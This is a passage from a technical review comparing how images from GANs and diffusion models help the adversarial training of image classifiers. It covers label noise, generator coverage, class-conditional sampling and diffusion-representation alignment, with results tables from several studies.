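The smaller network lost 2.58 points with the weaker labeller, and the larger one lost 3.75, so extra capacity gave no protection against wrong labels. This agrees with the theory, which includes accurate labels in both sets of conditions. A network with more capacity can also fit more of the wrong labels.

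The share of wrong labels in this test is unknown, because the labellers' accuracy was measured on photographs and nobody has true labels for the DDPM images. It was probably below a quarter for the labeller with 74.47% accuracy, since diffusion images tend to be easier to classify than photographs.

Adversarial training also tolerated some wrong labels in experiments with real but unlabelled CIFAR-10 photographs. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), robust accuracy stayed roughly flat as the share of randomly wrong labels rose from 1% to 20%, and fell by less than 10% when half were wrong. It also changed little between 7% and 23% wrong labels when the errors correlated with the image, as a classifier's mistakes do. Ordinary training was much more sensitive to correlated errors, losing 0.78 points of accuracy for every additional point of wrong labels.

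Better labels still helped in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (2019). Replacing a labeller that was right about 73% of the time with a method that reached 80% to 90% clearly raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The two studies are compatible if wrong labels do little damage until they make up about a fifth of all labels.

That threshold matters on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes. Gowal and colleagues' labeller was only 79.98% accurate there, and DDPM images raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by 2.48 points, compared with 6.29 on CIFAR-10. Wrong labels may partly explain the smaller gain, but CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many photographs per class. *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (2024) found that when the share of wrong pseudo-labels on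 CIFAR-100 rose from 30% to around 50%, robustness dropped by around 20% and clean accuracy by around 30%.

### Realism and coverage

For the other two tests, Gowal and colleagues treated BigGAN's distribution as the true one. They trained classifiers on mixtures of BigGAN images and Gaussian samples, and tested them on 10,000 new BigGAN images. They could therefore set the distance between the training distribution and the true one, which is impossible with photographs.

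In the realism test, the share of BigGAN images in the training mixture rose from zero to 100%. The classifiers became more robust as the mixture came closer to the true distribution. At 100% BigGAN images, ResNet-18, WRN-28-10 and the much larger WRN-70-16 all had close to zero error under attack, so network size hardly mattered.

In the coverage test, Gaussian samples always made up 99% of the training data. The remaining 1%, about ten images in a batch of 1,024, came from BigGAN. Gowal and colleagues increased the number of BigGAN classes one at a time, from none to all ten. Robust accuracy rose with the number of classes, but much more for large networks than for small ones. With all ten classes, WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points ahead of ResNet-18.

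Part of that lead arises because larger networks are more robust anyway. But when both networks trained only on real CIFAR-10 photographs, the difference was just 6.50 points, so the blurry images, which made up 99% of the mixture, seem to have hurt the small network far more. The realism test supports this reading. Its mixture with 1% BigGAN images is the same as the coverage test's mixture with all ten classes, and as the BigGAN share rose from 1% to 100%, most of the gap between the networks disappeared.

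This design let Gowal and colleagues hold the Gaussian share fixed and change only which classes the realistic images came from, whereas comparing two real generators changes realism, variety and label errors all at once. However, BigGAN images are a poor substitute for photographs. In a separate experiment, a WRN-28-10 trained on a million BigGAN images classified 94.95% of new BigGAN images correctly under attack, but only 43.34% of real test photographs. Gowal and colleagues suspect that BigGAN's low variety makes its images easy to classify. They had also trained only on the 20% of BigGAN samples that an ordinary classifier scored highest, a filter that would remove many of the hard images.

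A classifier that needs few examples to learn an easy distribution may learn enough from 1% realistic images, but it might learn much less from the same share of photographs. Leaving out whole classes is also a crude way to reduce coverage. A GAN with limited variety is more likely to produce every class but miss some kinds of cat or ship, and the test does not measure how much that would harm training.

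### Larger classifiers and imperfect images

From these tests, Gowal and colleagues conclude that the generator's quality matters less as the classifier grows, provided that coverage is sufficient. Real networks have limited capacity, so experiments are needed to show how far this holds for them. The most direct test on photographs would compare a good and a poor generator on both a small and a large classifier. If the conclusion is right, the choice of generator should matter less for the large classifier. But Gowal and colleagues used only one classifier architecture, WRN-28-10, when they compared four generators on real data.

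Some indirect evidence comes from CutMix, which deliberately produces unrealistic images by pasting a rectangle from one training image onto another. Rebuffi and colleagues added it to training with 500,000 extra photographs from the web. Robust accuracy fell from 63.05% to 62.06% for WRN-28-10 but rose from 65.88% to 66.56% for the larger WRN-70-16. When DDPM images replaced the web photographs, CutMix left the smaller network at 60.73% and raised the larger one from 63.58% to 64.20%. With no extra data, CutMix helped both networks about equally, by around three points, so capacity seems to become the limit only once good images are plentiful.

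ImageNet gives a weaker test. In the December 2021 revision of their paper, Gowal and colleagues added experiments with five million DDPM images, a perturbation limit of 4/255 and 80% real images.

| Network | Training epochs | Robust accuracy without DDPM images | Robust accuracy with DDPM images | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 42.57% | 42.75% | 0.18 |
| ResNet-152 | 200 | 44.44% | 45.30% | 0.86 |
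| ResNet-152 | 100 | 40.04% | 42.31% | 2.27 |

After 200 epochs, the larger network gained more, which Gowal and colleagues consider in line with their theory. But the two gains differ by only 0.68 points, which could easily be chance if ImageNet runs vary as much as the CIFAR-10 runs did. Doubling the training time from 100 epochs also cut ResNet-152's gain by more than half. The theory might lead one to expect the opposite, because its case for unlimited capacity also assumes unlimited computation, which suggests that longer training should make better use of imperfect images. Some of the benefit at 100 epochs may therefore have been faster learning, which the network trained on real images made up for with longer training.

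On CIFAR-10, a million DDPM images improved WRN-28-10, which has 36 million parameters, by 6.29 points, and WRN-70-16, which has 267 million, by a similar 6.44. The small gains on ImageNet may therefore be due less to network capacity than to the dataset's size, since with over a million real training photographs, generated ones are less necessary.

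## Side-by-side comparisons of GANs and diffusion models

In 2021, Sehwag and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues each compared robust classifiers trained on images from several generators. In both studies, images from the diffusion model DDPM gave the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier, ahead of every GAN. Adding images from StyleGAN, the best of the GANs, slightly lowered robust accuracy in one study and raised it by 3.73 points in the other.

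### Training on generated images alone

Sehwag and colleagues drew one million images from each of seven CIFAR-10 generators, one diffusion model and six GANs. For each set, they adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network with 11 million parameters, without any real images. They then measured its robust accuracy on real photographs, which is called transferred robustness. They also trained another ResNet-18 on each set in the ordinary way, and the last column of the table shows its clean accuracy on real photographs.

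| Training images | Type | Class-conditional | Transferred robustness | Clean accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | Diffusion | No | 53.1% | 94.8% |
| StyleGAN | GAN | Yes | 45.0% | 91.2% |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | No | 43.5% | 92.3% |
| E2GAN | GAN | No | 39.6% | 92.7% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | GAN | Yes | 33.7% | 87.4% |
| NDA | GAN | Yes | 33.4% | 84.9% |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | Yes | 32.4% | 86.7% |

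The same network reaches 48.7% when trained on the 50,000 real photographs, and only the DDPM images did better. StyleGAN fell 3.7 points short and DiffBigGAN 16.3 points. Adversarial training worked less well with a million images from any of these GANs than with the 50,000 photographs the GAN had learned from.

The DDPM set was 20 times as large as the real one, so its lead over real data does not show that a DDPM image is more useful than a photograph. Gowal and colleagues saw the same lead with a larger network. They think it is easy to explain if DDPM produces many more good and varied images than the training set contains.

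The choice of generator mattered about twice as much for adversarial training as for ordinary training. Robust accuracy varied by 20.7 points across generators, while clean accuracy after ordinary training varied by 9.9. The generators also ranked differently, so one that works well for ordinary training can be a poor choice for adversarial training. E2GAN's images gave the second-best classifier under ordinary training, 2.1 points behind DDPM's, but trailed DDPM's by 13.5 points in transferred robustness.

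Gowal and colleagues compared their WRN-28-10 trained on BigGAN images alone with one trained on DDPM images alone.

| Generator | Robust accuracy on new generated images | Robust accuracy on real photographs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 94.95% | 43.34% | 51.61 |
| DDPM | 64.17% | 58.43% | 5.74 |

This network reaches 54.44% when trained on real photographs alone. Using DDPM images raises that by 3.99 points, close to the 4.4-point gain that Sehwag and colleagues found with a smaller network and a different training recipe.

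The classifier trained on BigGAN images lost more than half of its robustness when tested on real photographs. The classifier trained on DDPM images was much less robust on its own generator's images than the BigGAN classifier was on BigGAN's, but it kept most of that robustness on real photographs. BigGAN's problem is therefore that its images differ from real ones, and drawing more samples does not remove that difference.

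### Adding generated images to real ones

Sehwag and colleagues also compared DDPM with a leading GAN on three datasets. They trained on batches that were half real and half generated images, with a weight of 0.4 on the real images.

| Dataset | GAN | Robust accuracy without generated images | With GAN images | With DDPM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN | 53.1% | 52.5% | 60.6% |
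| CelebA | StyleFormer | 60.2% | 63.1% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | BigGAN | 28.1% | 28.2% | 28.4% |

On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10 classifier, DDPM led StyleGAN by 8.1 points. Sehwag and colleagues had selected the 10 million most realistic of 15 million DDPM images, which gave DDPM an advantage. But 10 million randomly chosen DDPM images still gave 60.3%, so selection explains little of the lead.

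CelebA is a collection of face photographs, which the classifier had to sort into four classes by sex and whether the person was smiling. StyleFormer, a GAN built from transformer layers, came within 0.3 points of DDPM. Sehwag and colleagues report no repeated runs for these classifiers, and if CelebA runs vary as much as the CIFAR-10 runs in the other study, a margin of 0.3 points is too small to show which generator is better. The result still suggests that GAN images can be about as useful as diffusion images on some datasets. The gain from DDPM images is also uncertain, because it fell from 3.2 points to 1.5 when measured against a stronger baseline trained with TRADES.

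On ImageNet, the three results lie within 0.3 points of one another, so it is unclear whether either generator helped. BigGAN also supplied a million images and DDPM only 400,000, compared with about 1.2 million real photographs. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that DDPM outperforms the leading GAN on every dataset, but only the CIFAR-10 result is strong evidence for this.

Gowal and colleagues used a million images from each generator and mixed them with real images in a wide range of proportions. The table gives the best robust accuracy for each generator. VDVAE stands for Very Deep VAE.

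| Extra images | Robust accuracy at the best share | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.44% | |
| Blurry Gaussian samples | 55.37% | 0.93 |
| VDVAE | 55.51% | 1.07 |
| BigGAN | 55.99% | 1.55 |
| StyleGAN2 | 58.17% | 3.73 |
| DDPM | 60.73% | 6.29 |

VDVAE and BigGAN, both large neural networks, did little better than a Gaussian fitted to each class. Gowal and colleagues consider only the gains from StyleGAN2 and DDPM significant.

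StyleGAN2 images raised clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered photographs, by up to 3.45 points, DDPM images by up to 2.05 and BigGAN images by up to 1.27. VDVAE images did not raise it. On attacked photographs, DDPM images helped more than StyleGAN2 images.

Mixing in real images made the choice of generator less important. DDPM led BigGAN by 15.09 points when Gowal and colleagues trained on generated images alone, but by only 4.74 points when they mixed in the best share of real images for each generator. A high share of real images limits both the harm from a poor generator and the benefit from a good one.

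### Do GAN images lack variety?

Both groups suggest that GAN images are less useful because they are less varied. A classifier trained on only a few kinds of images has an easy task and learns little about the missing kinds.

Gowal and colleagues tested directly for missing variety in the generated images. They took 10,000 training photographs, the 10,000 test photographs and 10,000 images from each generator, and represented each image with 100 numbers computed from its Inception features. For each generated image, they then found the most similar other image among the training photographs, the test photographs and that generator's images. If a generator matched the real distribution perfectly, each of these three sets would supply about a third of the nearest neighbours.

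They also measured coverage, the share of test photographs that are the closest match in the test set to at least one generated image. For comparison, 10,000 real training photographs cover 52.27% of the test set.

| Generator | Nearest neighbour is a training photograph | Nearest neighbour is a test photograph | Nearest neighbour is another generated image | Coverage of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
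| Gaussian | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 12.24% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 33.76% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 39.06% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 48.29% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.10% |

The generators rank in the same order by coverage as by robust accuracy. StyleGAN2's images were slightly closer to the training photographs than to the test photographs, which Gowal and colleagues interpret as slight memorisation.

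However, these figures do not separate variety from realism. Generated images can be nearest to one another because they are all alike or because they are all far from real photographs. The second reason must apply to the Gaussian samples, which are blurry but varied. It may also apply to VDVAE, since a VAE is less likely than a GAN to leave out parts of the data. Low variety is therefore a more plausible explanation of BigGAN's score than of VDVAE's, although the two models had similar scores and similarly small gains in robustness.

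The gap between StyleGAN2 and DDPM is also hard to explain by coverage. The two models differed by only 0.81 points in coverage of the test set but by 2.56 points in robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues warn that distances between Inception features measure similarity inaccurately.

Some of BigGAN's missing variety may come from the filter that kept only its highest-scoring fifth of images. Gowal and colleagues applied this filter only to BigGAN and VDVAE. It improved VDVAE's FID from 36.88 to 26.44 but worsened BigGAN's from 11.07 to 13.78. The filter probably removed many of VDVAE's worst images, but it may have removed useful variety from BigGAN's. The filter is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Sehwag and colleagues describe no such filter for DiffBigGAN and DiffCrBigGAN, whose transferred robustness was also very low.

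GAN images may also contain telltale patterns. Sehwag and colleagues trained a tiny network with two convolutional layers to tell generated images from real ones. It was right 92.2% to 99.1% of the time for the six GANs but only 59.1% of the time for DDPM, where guessing would give 50%. Such a small network is unlikely to detect which kinds of cat or ship are missing, so it probably detects simple local patterns that most GAN images share. A classifier trained only on GAN images might rely on those patterns and lose robustness on photographs, which lack them. A ResNet-18 recognised DDPM images 98.3% of the time, so they also differ from real images, but the differences are harder to detect.

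A direct test of the variety explanation would reduce only the variety of one generator's samples, leaving their realism unchanged. Neither study did this with a GAN or a diffusion model.

### The disagreement over StyleGAN

With StyleGAN images, robust accuracy fell from 53.1% to 52.5% in one study and rose from 54.44% to 58.17% in the other. Chance could explain the 0.6-point fall, but not the gap between it and the other study's 3.73-point gain. The experiments differed in several ways.

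| | Sehwag and colleagues | Gowal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FID of the StyleGAN model | 2.92 | 2.57 |
| Number of generated images | 10 million | 1 million |
| Weight or share of real images | 0.4 for every generator | Best value for each generator |
| Labels | Class requested from the generator | Pseudo-labels from a classifier with 95.68% accuracy |
| Filtering of StyleGAN images | None | None |
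| Classifier | WRN-34-10 | WRN-28-10 |
| Training | 200 epochs, batches of 128 | 400 epochs, batches of 1,024, averaged weights |

The weight given to real images is the most likely cause. Sehwag and colleagues chose 0.4 after trying ten values with DDPM images and a ResNet-18, then used the same weight for StyleGAN images. But worse generated images usually need a higher weight on real ones, as the blurry Gaussian samples did, so StyleGAN images may need a higher weight than DDPM images do.

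The size of DDPM's lead fits this explanation. In the tests by Sehwag and colleagues, DDPM led StyleGAN by 8.1 points both with and without real images, although the networks differed. If the real images had made up for StyleGAN's faults, the lead should have shrunk, as BigGAN's deficit did when Gowal and colleagues adjusted the share of real images.

However, StyleGAN images are not always harmful at a weight of 0.4. When Sehwag and colleagues added 300,000 of them to AFHQ, a dataset of 15,000 photographs of animal faces, robust accuracy rose from 84.3% to 86.5% at a perturbation limit of 8/255, and from 93.3% to 93.5% at 4/255. Even imperfect images may have helped more here because there were so few real photographs.

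The number of images probably does not explain the disagreement, because the study that used more images had the worse result. When Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on StyleGAN images alone, robustness on real photographs kept improving as the number of images increased from 2,000 to 10 million. They measured robustness with a weak four-step attack, but their result gives no reason to expect ten million images to be worse than one million.

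How the images were labeled could matter more. If StyleGAN sometimes generates an image of the wrong class, the image keeps the requested label in the first study, whereas a classifier might correct the label in the second. Neither group measured how often this happens.

The 0.6-point fall may also come from an unfair comparison. Sehwag and colleagues attribute the 53.1% baseline to TRADES, but the loss they describe for their own training is the plain loss of Mądry and colleagues. If they used the plain loss with StyleGAN images, the fall reflects the change of loss as well as the added images. Gowal and colleagues used TRADES with and without generated images, so their gain of 3.73 points is easier to interpret, though it is slightly too high because they report the best result from several shares of generated images.

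Neither group filtered its StyleGAN images, so filtering cannot explain the disagreement. It does affect StyleGAN2's lead over BigGAN and VDVAE, whose images were filtered and might have done better or worse without it.

Repeating the first study's StyleGAN experiment with several weights on real images would be the simplest way to settle the matter. DDPM would still rank first whatever the result, because its images improved robust accuracy by 7.5 points in one study and 6.29 in the other.

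### Newer generators

In 2021, the main argument for GANs was speed. Sehwag and colleagues needed 23.8 hours on a machine with four graphics cards to generate a million DDPM images, even after cutting the number of steps from 1,000 to 250. They used StyleGAN for their experiment with up to 10 million images because its sampling was much faster. EDM, a later diffusion model, needs only about 20 steps, which removes much of the GANs' speed advantage.

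Huang and colleagues note that most recent attempts to improve adversarial training build on images from diffusion models. This work has mostly not repeated the comparison with other generators, so the evidence against GANs comes from models available in 2021, and newer GANs might do better. Both 2021 comparisons also predate flow-matching models, which learn to move samples along a path from noise to images, and consistency models, which compress the many denoising steps into one or a few. Consistency models would be especially useful to test because they could combine a GAN's speed with what a diffusion model has learned.

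Newer diffusion models appear to help more on ImageNet than earlier ones did. Gowal and colleagues' DDPM images added at most 2.27 points of robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Huang and colleagues generated four million images at 256 by 256 pixels with LightningDiT, a 2025 model that runs the diffusion process on compressed versions of images. At the same limit, adding these images raised the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, from 49.40% to 54.34%, and that of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from 51.62% to 54.88%.

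The better generator may not be the only reason, because both classifiers started from DINOv3, a network that had already learned general visual features from a large collection of images, and the training recipe also differed. Huang and colleagues did not test a GAN in the same setting, so their result shows that diffusion images can help on ImageNet but does not rule out that GAN images could help too.

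Text-to-image models could supply training images for almost any set of classes, but training on generated images does not by itself make a classifier robust. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compared classifiers trained on images from large diffusion models with classifiers trained on real images, without adversarial training. Those trained on generated images were significantly more vulnerable to perturbations of just 1/255, especially when they were trained with labels. The gains in the 2021 studies depend on attacking the generated images during training.

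A text-to-image model can also protect a classifier without supplying a large training set. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) uses the diffusion model to clean the classifier's input. The method adds random noise to an image, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and classifies the result. Repeating this many times and taking a majority vote gives a provable guarantee against small perturbations.

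Choi and colleagues generate a few reference images from the class names and use them to fine-tune both the diffusion model and the classifier. For a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, they report better robustness than with standard adversarial training. But their method runs a large diffusion model many times to classify each image. Its success does not show how useful that model's images would be for adversarial training.

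### Using what the diffusion model has learned internally

In February 2026, Huang and colleagues showed that a diffusion model can also improve adversarial training through its internal representations, which are the numbers its layers compute while removing noise from an image. These numbers contain information about what the image shows.

During training, the classifier receives an attacked image $x+\delta$ and computes its own representation $h_{\text{cls}}$. A frozen diffusion model receives the unattacked image with a little random noise added, written $x_t$, and computes a representation $h_{\text{diff}}$. A small network $g$ converts the classifier's representation into the format of the diffusion model's, and the loss rewards similarity between the two:

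$$L=L_{\text{AT}}-\lambda\,\text{sim}\big(g(h_{\text{cls}}(x+\delta)),\,h_{\text{diff}}(x_t)\big).$$

Here $L_{\text{AT}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss, sim is cosine similarity, and $\lambda$ is 1.2. Training takes about 4% longer on CIFAR-10 and 13% longer on ImageNet. The finished classifier no longer needs the diffusion model, so classifying an image takes the same amount of computation as before.

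| Dataset | Classifier | Generated images | Robust accuracy without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | None | 49.40% | 51.77% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% |

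On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model was the same EDM that had generated the extra images. Alignment still helped classifiers trained on up to 50 million of these images, so training on the images had not given the classifier everything useful that EDM had learned. But the gains are modest. With one million images, training for 800 epochs without alignment gave 63.96%, almost as much as 400 epochs with alignment.

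On ImageNet, generated images alone added 4.94 points for ConvNeXt-B, alignment alone added 2.37, and the two together added 7.02, close to the sum of the separate gains. For ViT-B/16, the corresponding gains were 3.26, 1.33 and 3.91 points.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the target had to come from a diffusion model. They trained the same type of encoder to classify noisy images instead of denoising them, and used it as the target with one million generated images. Robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% reached without any alignment. On ImageNet, they tried three widely used image models as targets: DINOv3, MAE and CLIP. Training collapsed within a few epochs each time, even when they reduced $\lambda$ to 0.1. Learning to generate images by removing noise therefore seems to matter, since neither training on noisy images nor having good general features was enough.

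Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, also raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when used as a target, without any further training on that dataset. Accuracy rose from 63.35% to 63.60%, a smaller gain than with EDM. The gain is only about twice the 0.13-point spread between runs, so it is weaker evidence than the EDM result.

A diffusion model's representations are not robust enough to replace adversarial training. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) trained small classifiers on a frozen diffusion model's representations without any attacked images. The classifiers' clean accuracy was between 71% and 82%, and one version reached 46.0% under AutoAttack. But the method adds random noise to each input, which can make an attack fail by chance. When Huang and colleagues used an attack that averages over the noise, robust accuracy dropped to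 17.3%. They also adversarially trained the diffusion model's encoder itself as a classifier, and it reached 55.76%, less than the 57.71% of an ordinary WRN-34-10 trained with alignment.

Generated images and alignment also changed the classifier in different ways. Huang and colleagues counted how many independent directions in a CIFAR-10 classifier's representation they had to keep to preserve 99% of its clean accuracy. With plain adversarial training, the classifier needed 14. Adding generated images reduced the number to 11, while adding alignment alone raised it to 42.

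The classifier uses fewer directions when trained on diffusion images. This complicates the explanation based on variety, since seeing a wider range of features might be expected to increase the number. Huang and colleagues suggest that the reduction may occur because diffusion images are easier to classify than photographs. But Gowal and colleagues had given the same reason for BigGAN's failure, so ease of classification alone cannot determine whether generated images are useful. Huang and colleagues tested only diffusion images. Measuring the directions used by a classifier trained on GAN images would show whether the reduction is particular to diffusion models.

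## Class-conditional against unconditional sampling

Wang and colleagues compared class-conditional and unconditional versions of the same generator, EDM. This comes closer to isolating the effect of class labels than comparing different generators, which differ in many other ways. With a million CIFAR-10 images from each version, classifiers reached 63.35% robust accuracy using the conditional images and 62.45% using the unconditional ones. Image quality, as measured by FID, explains little of this difference. The cause is still uncertain, because Wang and colleagues also labelled and filtered the two sets of images differently.

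### Two versions of EDM

Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs on each set, with 30% real images. They repeated the comparison for eight different denoising step counts, from 5 to 40. The table shows four of them.

| Steps | FID, conditional | FID, unconditional | Clean accuracy, conditional | Clean accuracy, unconditional | Robust accuracy, conditional | Robust accuracy, unconditional |
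|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 37.78 | 88.92% | 88.00% | 57.78% | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.477 | 2.637 | 90.96% | 89.40% | 62.81% | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.824 | 1.963 | 91.12% | 89.76% | 63.35% | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.883 | 2.011 | 91.03% | 89.44% | 63.03% | 62.24% |

Class-conditional sampling led unconditional sampling at all eight settings, by 0.59 to 0.93 points of robust accuracy and 0.92 to 1.69 points of clean accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained a classifier five times with conditional images sampled in 20 steps, its robust accuracy varied by only 0.12 points around the average, so chance is very unlikely to explain a lead of 0.90 points. Using labels also added little time, since generating five million images in 20 steps took 10.92 hours with them and 10.81 hours without.

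Better image quality, as measured by FID, does not seem to fully explain the advantage of conditional images. They had the lower FID at every number of steps, but conditional images made in 10 steps had a worse FID than unconditional images made in 20 (2.477 against 1.963) and still gave higher robust accuracy (62.81% against 62.45%). That difference of 0.36 points is only about twice what chance typically produces between two runs, but the difference in clean accuracy (90.96% against 89.76%) is much too large to be due to chance. The 10-step classifier also has an oddly high accuracy of 66.21% under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with about 64.5% at every higher number of steps, which may be a misprint.

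The size of the lead is also evidence against FID as the explanation. Going from 10 to 20 steps lowered the conditional images' FID by 0.65 and raised robust accuracy by 0.54 points. At that rate, the FID difference of 0.14 between the two versions at 20 steps would account for about 0.1 points of robust accuracy.

FID ignores labels, so it may not measure what matters here. Wang and colleagues' FID values are also close to the published figure for EDM, so they probably describe the unfiltered images, whereas the classifiers trained on the filtered ones.

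### Possible causes of the lead

A conditional generator can produce exactly as many images of cats as of ships. This advantage cannot explain its lead over the unconditional one, because Wang and colleagues kept 100,000 images labeled as each class in both sets.

The labels are a more likely cause. An ordinary classifier that correctly labels 96.15% of test photographs labelled the unconditional images, while each conditional image kept the class that EDM was asked to generate. In Gowal and colleagues' test of labellers, a WRN-28-10 gained about 0.12 points of robust accuracy for each point of labeller accuracy. At that rate, eliminating the classifier's 3.85% error rate would add about 0.5 points, roughly half of the lead. The true figure is probably lower, since the filter kept only the images that the classifier was most confident about, and those are more likely to have the right label.

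The filter also worked differently in the two sets. For the unconditional set, Wang and colleagues generated five million images, scored each by the classifier's highest confidence in any class, and kept the best 100,000 for each pseudo-label. For the conditional set, they kept the best-scoring fifth of each requested class. Both filters removed 80% of the images overall, but the first removed a larger share of the classes that EDM generated more often. This probably made little difference, because Sehwag and colleagues found that unconditional DDPM images were spread almost evenly over the ten classes, and EDM is likely to behave similarly.

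How the filter interacts with the labels may matter more. In the unconditional set, the same classifier assigned the labels and was used to select the images, so the filter could not remove images that the classifier had mislabeled with high confidence. In the conditional set, the label came from EDM, so the classifier could check it. This check works only if the score was the classifier's confidence in the requested class, which Wang and colleagues do not specify. If the score was the highest confidence in any class, a clear picture of a dog generated under the label "cat" could have passed.

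A conditional model may also produce better images of each class. Harvey and Wood (2023), in *Visual Chain-of-Thought Diffusion Models*, favour an explanation from earlier work, that the images of a single class vary in fewer ways than the whole dataset and so are easier to model. In one experiment, they grouped photographs of faces into clusters of similar images and used each image's cluster as its class. This lowered the FID from 3.53 to 2.56 for animal faces and from 6.39 to 5.24 for human faces. No human had labelled the clusters, but finding them relied on CLIP, a network trained on a large outside collection of captioned images. Harvey and Wood did not train classifiers on the generated images.

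On CIFAR-10, conditioning lowered EDM's FID much less. But FID pools all the classes, so it could fail to reflect improvements within them. Sehwag and colleagues' theory suggests that such improvements would help adversarial training, because their bound depends on the distance between real and generated images of the same class.

The experiment therefore rules out class balance, but it does not show whether the conditional model's lead comes from the labels, the filter or better modelling of each class. A simple follow-up would be to replace the requested classes of the conditional images with the classifier's labels and train again. If the lead disappeared, the labels would be the cause. Repeating the comparison without a filter would test the filter's effect. Wang and colleagues did not filter sets of more than a million images, but they generated those sets only with the conditional model.

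### The opposite result across generators

In Sehwag and colleagues' comparison of seven generators, classifiers trained only on images from the unconditional models had an average robust accuracy of 45.4% on real photographs, compared with 36.1% for those trained only on images from the four class-conditional models.

The unconditional models have a higher average partly because they include DDPM, the only diffusion model. Without it, their average falls to 41.6%, which is still higher than the conditional average. But three of the four conditional models were versions of BigGAN, and all three scored between 32.4% and 33.7%. The fourth, StyleGAN, scored 45.0%, more than either unconditional GAN. The averages therefore mostly compare BigGAN with other designs.

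A second problem is that the two sets of images were labelled differently. Sehwag and colleagues labelled the unconditional images with LaNet, a classifier with 99.0% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, while each conditional image kept the class requested from the generator. A network trained on LaNet's labels can pick up some of what LaNet has learned, an advantage missing from training on the conditional GANs' images.

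This might explain why, in ordinary training, images from the two unconditional GANs, WGAN-ALP and E2GAN, gave slightly higher clean accuracy than StyleGAN's despite much worse FIDs (12.96 and 11.26, against 2.92 for StyleGAN). Labelling the StyleGAN images with LaNet would show how much of the difference came from the labels, but Sehwag and colleagues do not report doing so.

Even LaNet's labels were less reliable on generated images than its test accuracy suggests. Sehwag and colleagues labelled DDPM images with three classifiers whose test accuracies were 98.5%, 98.7% and 99.0%, and the labels differed for up to 10% of the images. If they differed for 10%, at least one classifier must have mislabelled more than 3% of the images, over twice its error rate on photographs. Some of the images the classifiers disagreed on were hard even for a person to classify. Removing the images on which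 two of the classifiers disagreed, both with less than 90% confidence, raised robust accuracy by only 0.1 points.

### Wrong classes and datasets with many classes

It is unclear how often class-conditional generators produce images of the wrong class. Wang and colleagues scored their conditional images with a classifier but did not report how often its label differed from the requested class.

Their larger sets give some indirect evidence that EDM usually draws the requested class, because for these sets they skipped the filter and used the requested classes as labels. With the same network and length of training, five million unfiltered images gave 64.05% robust accuracy, compared with 63.35% for one million filtered images. The result would probably have been worse if EDM often drew the wrong class, although the larger number of images could hide a small loss.

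Conditional sampling should matter more on CIFAR-100, where Wang and colleagues' labeller labelled only 80.47% of test photographs correctly. They did not test an unconditional EDM there, so the nearest comparison is with Rebuffi and colleagues, who used a million images from an unconditional DDPM. Wang and colleagues' classifiers, trained on a million class-conditional EDM images, had higher robust accuracy by the following margins.

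| Network | Lead on CIFAR-10, in points | Lead on CIFAR-100, in points |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 2.62 | 3.59 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1.34 | 4.05 |

The larger leads on CIFAR-100 are consistent with pseudo-labels doing more harm there. But the new generator also lowered the FID more on CIFAR-100 (from 5.58 to 2.09) than on CIFAR-10 (from 3.28 to 1.82), and the training recipes differed.

CIFAR-100 remains difficult even when the generator supplies the labels. Sehwag and colleagues used a class-conditional DDPM for that dataset, and its images added only 3.4 points of robust accuracy, while images from their unconditional DDPM added 7.5 points on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues saw a similar difference between the datasets when they used pseudo-labels for both. Changing the classifier architecture also helped little. In 2026, Huang and colleagues trained on a million class-conditional CIFAR-100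 images and reached 35.72% with a WRN-28-10 and 36.52% with a vision transformer.

The number of training photographs may be a bigger obstacle than the labels. TinyImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training photographs each. Samples from a class-conditional EDM trained only on those photographs raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. Wang and colleagues reached 31.30% by using an EDM trained on all of ImageNet and requesting the same 200 classes.

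Harvey and Wood found that, with little training, conditioning on very detailed information made images worse, and they suspect that the model sees each condition too rarely. Having many classes could hurt a generator in the same way. But a dataset with many classes can still benefit greatly from generated images. On Traffic Signs, which has 43 classes and about 900 training images per class, Ouyang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 46.03% to 56.01% with images from a class-conditional DDPM. Signs of the same type look much alike, which probably makes them easier to generate than photographs of animals.

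### Guidance strength

A class-conditional diffusion model can also exaggerate the requested class. In classifier-free guidance, the model predicts the noise in an image $x_t$ twice, once with the class $y$ and once without it, and the sampler uses

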